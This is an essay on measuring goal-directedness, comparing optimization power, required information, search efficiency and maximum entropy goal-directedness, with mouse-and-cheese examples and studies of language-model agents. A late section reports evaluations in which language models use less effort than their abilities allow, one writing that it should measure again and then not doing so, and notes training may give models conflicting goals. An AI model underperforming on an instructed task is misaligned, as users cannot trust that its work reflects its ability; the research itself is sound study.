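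An event that cannot happen can change a system's grade. Suppose we divide the utility reached by the average default utility, with both measured from the worst outcome. Cheese worth 1 then scores log₂(1 / 0.125) = 3 bits. If the list of outcomes also includes an impossible earthquake with a utility of −100, the same cheese scores log₂(101 / 100.125), or about 0.01 bits. With the fraction as worded in the post, adding the earthquake instead raises the mouse's score from 0 to 2.99 bits.

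The post also examines a construction by John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents. He turns any utility function into a probability distribution, q(x) = 2^U(x) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A code designed for this distribution needs, on average,

log₂ Z − E[U]

bits to describe the outcome, so raising the expected utility by one saves one bit. One action's advantage over another in bits is therefore the same number as its advantage in utility. If we say that the cheese is worth 10 instead of 1, the mouse's advantage over an empty-handed rival becomes ten times as large.

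### What the score leaves out

Optimization power measures how surprising a result would be if nothing were optimizing. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky therefore treats highly optimized events as strong evidence of a process that produces them. A reader's comment on the post describes a case where this inference fails. If every possible optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence that no optimizer was at work, even though chance would produce a result that good only once in 1,024 attempts.

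The score also needs a preference ordering, so it has the same problem of attributing a goal. Any sequence of 30 coin tosses scores 30 bits if a mind wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky answers that attributing a goal must shorten the whole description of events, including the description of the goal. Attributing a goal to the coin does not shorten the description, because stating the goal takes as long as listing the tosses. This rule excludes many goals tailored to past behaviour, but not short ones such as following the lamp.

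The score does not depend on how the system reached the result. Another comment on the post compares a process that climbs a single hill with one that finds the highest peak among many. The two get the same score if their summits are equally rare, although the second search seems to take more ability. Yudkowsky replied that this concerns effort, which varies with the searcher, since a problem that is easy for one mind may be too hard for another.

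A comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives a sharper objection. An agent has two buttons that are equally easy to press. One brings about the best world the agent could want, and the other produces a taco. If there are 2⁴⁰ possible outcomes, the best one scores 40 bits of optimization power, while a taco that beats only half of them scores 1. Both buttons require zero information, because the agent can press either one without observing anything.

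A defender could say that the agent only chose between two futures, which is worth 1 bit, and that whoever built and wired the buttons did the rest. This changes the default from "any possible world" to "a random press". The same comment argues that this change hides the difficulty. A good default would have to reflect that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, but working out what is easy and hard in each place was the original problem.

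### Comparing the cost with that of random search

Yudkowsky's own suggestion for measuring intelligence, in *Optimization*, is to divide optimization power by the resources used. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, developed a measure that has the cost built in. They define search efficiency as

K = log₁₀ (τ_blind / τ_agent)

where τ_agent is the average cost for a system to reach its goal and τ_blind is the average cost for a random walk in the same situation. The cost can be time, energy or a number of steps. Each unit of K means that the system is ten times as efficient, which corresponds to 3.32 bits.

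For the eight-box mouse, a random searcher that forgets which boxes it has opened needs eight attempts on average, and a mouse that smells the cheese needs one. K is log₁₀ 8, about 0.9, which is 3 bits in base 2. If the random searcher remembers the empty boxes, it needs 4.5 attempts on average, and K falls to 2.2 bits.

Chis-Ciure and Levin estimated K for an amoeba, *Dictyostelium*, that moves ten cell lengths towards a chemical source. They used published measurements of how amoebas wander to calculate that a random walk would take about 17,500 seconds. The real cell takes about 100 seconds, so K is between 2.18 and 2.30. Another standard formula for the random walk halves the estimated time and lowers K to about 1.9 to 2.0.

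Their other case is a flatworm whose head disintegrates in barium chloride and grows back resistant to it within 37 days. About 2,700 gene transcripts differ between the resistant heads and ordinary ones. Chis-Ciure and Levin assumed that resistance requires the right change in just ten of them, which allows 5.6 × 10²⁷ combinations. If 100,000 stem cells each tried one combination every 30 hours, testing every combination would take about 10²⁰ years. The worm's K is therefore about 21, or 70 bits.

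Chis-Ciure and Levin call this a conservative estimate, but it depends heavily on the imagined random searcher. If five genes were enough, the same calculation would give a K of 8.6. The calculation also gives the searcher no credit for a combination that is nearly right, whereas real cells may improve step by step. They acknowledge that K is only as good as the model of random search behind it, and argue that its virtue is making such choices explicit. The 70 bits measure avoided search, not how much the worm's cells sensed.

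K works well for the two buttons. A random presser needs two attempts on average to press a particular one, so pressing either is worth 1 bit. But K differs from required information when a habit is enough to reach the goal. If the cheese is always in box 3, a mouse that always opens box 3 saves as much searching as one that follows its nose, so both score 3 bits on K and zero on required information.

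### How much one bit of observation can unlock

Wentworth conjectured that a system can perform one more bit of optimization for each additional bit it observes about its surroundings.

To state the conjecture precisely, he gave the system a randomly chosen goal G and defined the bits of optimization as the greatest possible mutual information between the goal and the outcome Y:

bits of optimization = max I(G;Y)

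The definition measures how precisely the system can steer by how much an onlooker could learn about the goal from the outcome. Suppose a lamp has a switch at each end of a staircase and lights up when exactly one of them is on. Somebody sets the upper switch at random. A person at the bottom who cannot see the upper switch has no control over the lamp, which is lit half the time whatever they do. Someone who can see it can choose whether the lamp is lit. One bit of observation therefore gives exactly one bit of optimization, as the conjecture predicts.

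The conjecture is false in general. Suppose a channel carries messages of a million bits if the sender also enters a random 50-bit password, and otherwise outputs only zeros. A sender without the password guesses correctly about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, so the channel delivers about a billionth of a bit per attempt on average. Observing the 50-bit password therefore adds about a million bits of optimization, or 20,000 for each bit observed.

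| Password bits known | Chance of entering the password correctly | Bits delivered on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.000000001 |
| 30 | 1 in a million | about 1 |
| 40 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| 49 | 1 in 2 | 500,000 |
| 50 | certain | 1,000,000 |

Each additional bit doubles the chance of a correct password and so doubles the total. The last bit alone is worth 500,000.

Information theorists already knew of a simpler example. Jafar's *Capacity with Causal and Non-Causal Side Information* describes a channel that accepts any whole number from 0 to 2N − 1. At each use, the channel is randomly in one of two states. In one it transmits even numbers and erases odd ones, and in the other it does the reverse. A sender who does not know the state can transmit ½ log₂ N + ½ bits per use, and one who does can transmit log₂(N + 1). With N at about a million, that is 10.5 bits without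 the bit that identifies the state and 20 with it. The gain grows without limit as N increases.

How much an extra bit of information adds to a channel's capacity depends on who gets it and when. Jafar proves that giving the receiver one extra bit can never add more than one bit of capacity. The sender can benefit from knowing the channel's present state but not its past states, because each new state is independent of the earlier ones.

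One bit should do little more than double the total, because a system that lacks the bit can guess it and be right half the time. Such a system should already achieve about half of what it could achieve with the bit. This is only a rough argument, and it cannot be exactly right, because in the lamp example one bit raised the total from zero.

### Worlds arranged like a lock

A password is powerful because somebody has already built a lock that responds to it. Most facts don't have a mechanism like this, so knowing the position of one leaf in a forest doesn't let anyone rearrange the forest. The examples may therefore overstate what information can do, since they leave out what the sender must know about the channel and what the channel's builder did.

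A toy world shows how much knowledge of the rules adds. It consists of one string of about a billion bits, and its laws are a list of instructions of the form "if these two bits match, swap those two". Specifying a position in the string takes 30 bits and each instruction contains four positions, so each swap takes 120 bits to describe. A lock that moves a million bits into place therefore takes 120 million bits to describe in full. On this count, a system has to know many more bits than it can optimize.

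But regular laws can be compressed. The rule "If these two bits match, swap this whole stretch with that one" takes four positions and a length to specify, or about 140 bits. The leverage then returns, because 140 bits of rules and one bit of key control a million bits. Real laws of nature are regular in this way. A chemist who knows which catalyst turns nitrogen and hydrogen into ammonia can make fertiliser by the tonne, although naming the catalyst takes very few bits. She still has to know that the tank contains the right gases, and someone has to supply them.

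The lock argument therefore does not restore the one-for-one rule. It shows that large leverage depends on the laws and on how things are already arranged. When we measure optimization power, we attribute that leverage to whoever turns the key.

### Why the Touchette-Lloyd theorem still holds

The Touchette-Lloyd theorem is consistent with the password example, though the two seem to conflict. The theorem allows at most one extra bit of entropy reduction per bit of information, where "extra" means beyond the best any blind policy can do from any starting distribution.

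Suppose the receiver's screen starts with a million random bits, and a correct password lets the sender replace them with a chosen message. A sender who reads the password removes a million bits of entropy. If the password were always the same, a blind sender could remove as many by always entering it. The blind maximum is therefore a million bits, which includes the effect of the lock, and under the theorem a sender who reads the password can remove at most that plus the information used.

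The theorem limits how predictable a system can make the outcome, while Wentworth's definition measures how many different outcomes the system can choose between. In the original password channel, even a blind sender can make the outcome certain by always sending zeros, since the receiver then gets zeros whether or not the password is right.

Counting all the information the sender uses removes the apparent paradox. Write O for what the system observes and A for its action. If the goal is independent of O, and the outcome depends on the goal only through the action, then

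I(G;Y) ≤ I(G;A|O)

The right-hand side is the information that the action carries about the goal, which van Dijk and colleagues minimise to get relevant goal information. To be able to deliver any million-bit message, the sender's actions must carry a million bits about which message to send, as well as 50 bits about the password. The million bits are information about the sender's goal, and the password is needed only to get the message through.

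### When the two measures must agree

For a system with one fixed goal that it either meets or misses, the relation between the two measures can be made exact. Let q be the success rate of the best blind policy, and let f(s) be the fraction of the available actions that succeed in state s. If the state and action together determine success, the required information for perfect success lies between two versions of optimization power:

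log₂(1/q) ≤ I_req(1) ≤ Σ p(s) log₂(1/f(s))

The left side takes the best blind policy as the default, and the right side takes a random action.

The lower limit holds because mutual information measures how far the real pairs of states and actions differ from pairs made by shuffling the same actions among the states. Shuffled actions don't depend on the state, so they succeed at most a fraction q of the time, whereas the real ones always succeed. That difference alone means the mutual information is at least log₂(1/q) bits. The upper limit comes from a policy that picks at random among the actions that work in each state. Its mutual information is at most the average of log₂(1/f(s)), so the minimum over all policies cannot be higher.

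The table applies the formula to four cases of perfect success.

| Case | Against the best blind policy | Required information | Against a random action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight boxes, equally likely | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Cheese in box 3 on 90% of days | 0.15 bits | 0.75 bits | 3 bits |
| One of two buttons, always the same one | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| One fixed message through the password channel | 50 bits | 50 bits | 1,000,050 bits |

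The measures must agree when the two limits coincide, which happens when the same fraction of actions succeeds in every state and no blind habit does better than choosing at random, as with the eight equally likely boxes. Where a habit works well, required information falls below optimization power measured against random action. The gap can be arbitrarily large, because a longer message adds bits to the last column of the password row and none to the others.

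If optimization power is measured against the best blind policy, the information requirement can instead exceed it by any amount. Suppose the cheese is in box 3 on 90% of days, and on the other days it is in one of 2¹⁰⁰ other places. Always opening box 3 works 90% of the time, so perfect success scores only 0.15 bits of optimization power. But perfect success requires about 10.5 bits of information on average, because on the other 10% of days the mouse has to find one place among 2¹⁰⁰.

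Imperfect success separates the measures even in the eight-box room. The lower limit for a success rate u that is at least q becomes

u log₂(u/q) + (1 − u) log₂((1 − u)/(1 − q))

At 80% this gives 1.72 bits, which equals the required information. The average optimization power is 2.4 bits because it counts every success in full and subtracts nothing for the misses.

Each measure fits a different idea of what a goal-directed system does. Required information fits the idea that such a system adjusts its actions to its circumstances, so the button presser scores zero however good the resulting world is. Optimization power fits the idea that the system gets outcomes it wants that would otherwise be unlikely. Yudkowsky was interested in the second idea because an AI that could steer events on a global scale would matter to humanity even if it worked mechanically. Someone worried about who can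 reach the button has good reason to care about the 40 bits, which measure how much depends on the press, even if the person presses it by accident.

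## Does predicting behaviour from a goal give a better grade?

Optimization power and required information both start from how well a system succeeds. Another family of measures starts from how well an observer can predict the system. On this view, a mouse is goal-directed to the extent that assuming it wants cheese helps predict which way it will go.

### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett proposed the idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971). An observer who takes what he calls the intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent. The observer works out what the system ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs and wants. An observer who takes the physical stance instead predicts behaviour from the system's construction and the laws of physics.

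According to Dennett's *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), anything that this strategy can predict and explain is an intentional system, "whatever its innards". A mouse that plans and a mouse with eight reflexes therefore get the same grade, as they do when graded by required information.

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018) compare the two stances on three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws predict its path better. For a thermostat, "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, contains a network that picks strong moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and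 predicts a great deal.

### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation. They describe a device directly by its rule for turning inputs into outputs, and an agent by the utility function it pursues. They give the two kinds of description equal odds beforehand and update those odds with Bayes' rule, so the probability that a system is an agent becomes

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

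where each M is the probability of the observed behaviour, averaged over all descriptions of that kind.

The test used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to the cell in front of it and to its own last move, which gives 24 situations and about 10¹⁴ possible rules. An agent wanted one of the balloons and took the best route to it, apart from occasional random moves. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each M, so a lower number means a better prediction.

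| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| In circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Along the walls, turning at each corner | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Towards one balloon, then off to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| At random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The verdicts are sensible, though the path with a change of target is classified as an agent's only because the calculation allows goals to change. If the goal is held fixed, its score as an agent is 92.1.

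The odds make a poor grade, however. They favour an agent by about 940 to 1 for the direct path and about 98,000 to 1 for the roundabout path. The roundabout traveller isn't a hundred times as goal-directed; its odds are higher because it took more steps, which provided more evidence. The odds indicate whether there is a goal at all, and they also depend on which devices the observer considers. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that the probability is subjective.

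### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* introduces maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which gives a degree instead of a probability. MEG measures how much better an observer predicts a system's actions by assuming that the system pursues a given goal than by assuming that it acts at random. Calculating MEG takes four steps.

1. Choose a utility function U.
2. For each average utility that some policy could reach, find the policy that reaches it while being as random as possible, meaning that it has the highest entropy of actions given states. These policies model pursuit of the goal at every level of skill.
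3. Score each model by the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the system's actual actions, and keep the best.
4. Subtract the score of a model that gives every action the same probability.

For a single decision the models have the form

π_β(a|s) = exp(βU(s,a)) / Z(s)

This is the formula for the best policy under required information, without the factor p(a), which describes the system's own habits. The policy instead starts from an even choice among all the actions. The number β again measures how strongly the goal steers the choice, and at β = 0 the model picks every action with equal probability.

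For the mouse that picks the correct one of two boxes 80% of the time, the best model also picks correctly 80% of the time. Its average log-probability is −0.50 in natural units, compared with −0.69 for an even guess. MEG is the difference, 0.19 in natural units or 0.278 bits, which equals the required information.

MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties.

- Changing the units or the zero point of the utility function leaves MEG unchanged. Without a separate model for each level of skill, this would fail. If one simply put the utility into the formula with β fixed at 1, a mouse that always gets the cheese would seem better predicted when cheese counts as 2 instead of 1.
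- MEG is zero for a system that chooses evenly at random. It can't exceed the sum, over all decisions, of the logarithm of the number of actions, and it reaches that limit when the system follows the only best policy.
- MEG is zero for any goal that the system's actions can't affect. All policies then do equally well, so the only model left is the random one.

Reversing the sign of the utility also leaves MEG unchanged. If one of two boxes holds cheese, a mouse that always opens the empty box scores 1 bit for the goal of eating cheese, the same as a mouse that always opens the other box. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, and mention that one could put a minus sign on the score of any policy that does worse than chance. With eight boxes, a mouse that never opens the correct one scores only log₂(8/7), or 0.19 bits, since avoiding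 one box in eight is easy to do by luck.

### Why MEG is never below the required information

The agreement in the two-box room follows from a general relation. Under the model with parameter β, the average log-probability of the mouse's actions is

β E[U] − Σ p(s) ln Z(s)

in natural units. The mouse enters this expression only through its average utility, E[U]. As β varies, the expression is greatest where the model's own average utility equals the mouse's. At that point the mouse and the model give the same value, so the model's actions can stand in for the mouse's. The average log-probability of a policy's own actions is minus their entropy, which leaves

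MEG = log₂|A| − H_β(A|S)

where |A| is the number of actions and H_β(A|S) is the entropy of the action, given the state, under the matching model.

The model also reaches the mouse's level of success, u, so the mutual information between its states and actions can't be less than the required information. Since the entropy of |A| actions is at most log₂|A|,

I_req(u) ≤ H_β(A) − H_β(A|S) ≤ log₂|A| − H_β(A|S) = MEG

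Any system that does better than chance therefore has a MEG at least as high as its required information. A system that does worse than chance has zero required information, so the inequality shows only that its MEG is at least zero.

MEG and required information are equal when the model, averaged over all states, uses every action equally often. This happens whenever the cheese is equally likely to be in each box, so with eight such boxes and 80% success, both measures give 1.72 bits. When some actions work better on average than others, MEG is higher because it also counts the system's preference for those actions, even if that preference is only a habit. If the cheese is in box 3 on 90% of days, a mouse that follows its nose scores 3 bits on MEG and 0.75 on required information, while one that always opens box 3 scores 2.25 and zero. Both measures put the two mice 0.75 bits apart, but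 MEG is 2.25 bits higher for each.

### Four rooms with eight boxes

The table compares the three measures in rooms where the mouse gets the cheese every day. Optimization power here counts outcomes, one for each box where the mouse could end up.

| Room | Required information | Optimization power | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese equally often in each box | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Cheese always in box 3 | 0 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
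| Cheese in every box | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| A sloping floor slides the mouse to the cheese whatever it does | 0 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits |

The sloping floor is a problem for optimization power, at least in this version, because the mouse's score includes the floor's effect. Taking the floor's normal effect as the default would fix this. MEG doesn't need this change, because every action leads to the same utility.

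The room with the fixed cheese is harder to judge. People who think the mouse is after the cheese will prefer MEG's 3 bits to zero, but MEG gives 3 bits to any mouse that always opens box 3, even one that would keep doing so if the cheese moved. That mouse would score zero in the room where the cheese moves. If the experimenter then started putting the cheese in box 3 every day, the mouse's score would rise to 3 bits, although nothing about it had changed.

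This happens because MEG compares the goal only with random choice, and a fixed habit is far from random. The method in *Agents and Devices* would at least compare the goal with the rule "always open box 3", which predicts the mouse just as well. To tell the two mice apart, an observer has to move the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG describes behaviour only in the circumstances observed, so two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice leads them to different places. They suggest that measuring under deliberate interventions might help tell real goals from spurious ones, and leave that to later work.

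### Copied, useless and renamed actions

MEG's reliance on an even choice among actions creates a difficulty that required information avoids. Suppose the two-box mouse can reach the right-hand box by two equally good routes, and the observer lists them as separate actions. The list now has three entries. A mouse that always succeeds has one suitable action when the cheese is on the left and two when it is on the right, so the matching model has an average entropy of half a bit. MEG is

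log₂ 3 − 0.5 = 1.085 bits

instead of 1 bit, although the mouse does exactly what it did before. With a thousand routes to the right-hand box, MEG would be about 5 bits, and it would keep growing as the observer listed more. The required information stays at 1 bit throughout.

Useless actions have a similar effect. If the observer adds eight ways of sitting still to the eight boxes, a successful mouse's MEG rises from 3 bits to 4, while its required information stays at 3. The extra bit is defensible, because a mouse that ignores more distractions gives more evidence of wanting the cheese, but MEG then depends on how many ways of sitting still the observer decides to count.

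Renaming actions can reduce required information to zero, but it does not affect MEG, because an even choice among eight actions stays even however the observer shuffles their names from state to state. Polani's shuffle of the names on a grid raised the information needed per step more than sixfold, but the agent's MEG would not change. The corridor mouse scores 10 bits whether its actions are "left" and "right" or "turn" and "keep going". But halving the length of its steps still doubles the score, and describing the whole walk as one choice still cuts it to 1 bit.

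### When the goal is unknown

If the observer does not know the goal, MacDermott and colleagues take the largest MEG over a class of utility functions. The class can include every function of a chosen target variable. If the target is whether the mouse eats, only three cases matter, because changing a utility function's units or zero point makes no difference: the mouse prefers eating, prefers not eating, or doesn't care.

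The score then depends heavily on the choice of target. If the target includes the actions themselves, a tailored goal gives the highest possible score to any system that always does the same thing in the same state, so MacDermott and colleagues advise leaving the actions out. Tailored goals can still be about outcomes, and the score varies with the outcome chosen. The turntable mouse whose misses are always one place short has a MEG of 1.72 bits if the target is whether it eats, and 2.28 bits if the target is where the cheese stops.

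MacDermott and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If a system's actions affect a distant target only through some intermediate variables, its MEG for the intermediates is at least as high as its MEG for the target. A system directed at an outcome next week must therefore look at least as directed at some outcome tomorrow. This means an observer can detect a goal without watching the system indefinitely, but can't easily tell whether that goal is an end in itself or a means to a later one.

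They tested both versions of MEG on a grid of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent has to reach a goal in the top right corner. A cliff runs along the top row, and wind sometimes pushes the agent one square too far towards it. The agent gets 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 on the cliff and loses 1 on any other square. For the version where the goal is unknown, they used a small neural network to find the utility function over squares that best predicted the agent's behaviour.

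In one experiment the agent made random moves a certain fraction of the time.

| Share of random moves | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |

Both scores fall as the agent makes more mistakes, which is how a grade of goal-directedness should behave. But the reward the agent pursued predicts its behaviour much less well than a goal fitted to that behaviour. This is probably because MEG's models make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, while this agent was as likely to make one beside the cliff as anywhere else. So the utility function that best predicts a system's behaviour may not be the one the system has.

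The other experiment enlarged the goal from one square to four and used a perfect agent each time. MEG for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and then 16.8, before rising slightly to 18.9. MEG for the best goal the search found stayed between 32 and 36, because the perfect agent always headed for the nearest part of the goal and so behaved like an agent whose goal was only that part. Making the task easier therefore gave less evidence that the agent was pursuing the full goal, but about as much evidence that it was pursuing a narrower one. With a single goal square, the search reached 34.3, below the 37.8 for the true reward. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the search can miss the best function, so its results are lower limits.

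### The case against any objective measure

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* criticises MEG using altered versions of the mouse's task. In one, there is no cheese, so every strategy is equally good and a mouse looking for cheese can't be told from one wandering at random. In another, a stone that can't move replaces the mouse. In the last, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that a score of zero in such cases shows only that all behaviour scores the same, not that the mouse lacks the goal. They add that the theorem about goals a system can't affect may or may not cover the black hole, depending on how one formalises "affect".

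MEG handles part of this problem well, because it gives zero whenever every action brings the same utility, whether or not the observer's diagram has an arrow from the mouse's choice to the outcome. The black hole is like the sloping floor in this respect, and zero is the right score for what we can learn from the behaviour. But the problem remains if the target records the side from which the mouse fell in. A mouse that always goes left would then score 1 bit for a goal that nobody had in mind.

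A MEG of zero also doesn't prove that the goal is missing, since a hungry mouse in an empty room may want cheese badly. MacDermott and colleagues make the same point and treat MEG as a measure of the evidence that a set of variables provides. On that reading, MEG grades how visible a goal is in one situation, so the same mouse can score high in one room and zero in the next.

Rajcic and Søgaard also raise an objection that applies beyond toy cases. MEG assumes one agent in surroundings that don't respond to it. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, which depends on what the other expects of it. The diagrams behind MEG can't contain such loops. Methods from game theory can handle them, but the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

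Another reason Rajcic and Søgaard give for denying that any measure can be objective is that several attributions of goals can predict a system equally well. Dennett's view leaves room for a milder conclusion. He holds that beliefs are objective even though an observer can detect them only by using the predictive strategy. Once the actions and targets are fixed, how well a given goal predicts a given mouse is a matter of fact, and two observers who make the same choices will calculate the same MEG. The question of which choices to make remains open. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves allow that such measures can be practical tools if users state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings.

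### How far a system uses its abilities

All the measures so far reward skill. A mouse with a blocked nose scores low however hard it tries. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate trying from skill. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance with its abilities − random performance)

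so a system that does as well as its abilities allow scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. For mice looking for cheese in one of eight boxes, the formula gives the following.

| Mouse | Success rate | Best possible with its nose | GD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smells only which half to try, and goes there | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| Smells the exact box, opens it four times in five | 80% | 100% | 0.77 |
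| Smells the exact box, always opens the one by the door | 12.5% | 100% | 0 |
| Smells nothing, picks at random | 12.5% | 12.5% | undefined |

The mouse with the weak nose scores 1, which seems fairer than the 0.08 it got from dividing required information by information used. The score again does not reflect how much a system does, so a working thermostat also scores 1.

It is hard to find out what a system could do. Everitt and colleagues gave language models tasks that divide into parts. In one, a model had three to five blocks and had to build the tallest tower it could from two of them. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, using a tool with a typical error of 10%. In a separate test, it only had to estimate one block's height. The researchers then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size as the model's in that test and always stacked the two blocks it estimated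 to be tallest. They took the average height of the simulated towers as the best the model could do.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Newer models have since replaced all eight. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full marks. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, and this order differed from their ranking by performance. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but didn't close the gap.

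In the tower task, the shortfall was in information. Averaging four measurements halves the error of a single one, so a model that stopped measuring early gathered less information than it could have used. Required information would give a careless builder a lower grade than a careful one, but it would give the same lower grade to a careful builder with a worse measuring tool, so it can't distinguish carelessness from a poor tool.

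The method assumes that a model tries harder at a short task than at a long one. A model that was careless in both would seem to have low ability and full goal-directedness. The score also covers only the goal in the instructions. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may have given a model other goals, such as finishing quickly, that conflict with careful measurement.

### Looking inside

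A system may also fail because it is wrong about its surroundings. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that a model of the world guides an agent's behaviour. Under that assumption, they derive limits on how well anyone who sees only the behaviour can predict what the agent will do in new environments. The obvious next step is to look for that model.

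Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, measured how often GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, moved optimally when crossing grids of up to 15 by 15 cells with the whole grid in view. The share of optimal moves fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, but a useless key did. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards it.

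The researchers then trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstructed maps had about three in four cells correct and placed the model and its goal close to their true positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed map. This suggests that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate internal map rather than weak pursuit of the goal. Some of the agreement may be due to chance, because two of the four moves are often optimal on an open grid.

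Rajcic and Søgaard had less success looking inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and tried to tell from the weights which task each had learned, but their classifiers did no better than chance. Arghal and colleagues read a model's activity during a task, which may be easier to interpret than its weights. But reading a map in that activity doesn't prove that the model uses the map to choose its actions. When the researchers altered the activity as if the goal had moved, the model's choices changed only if they altered every layer at once.
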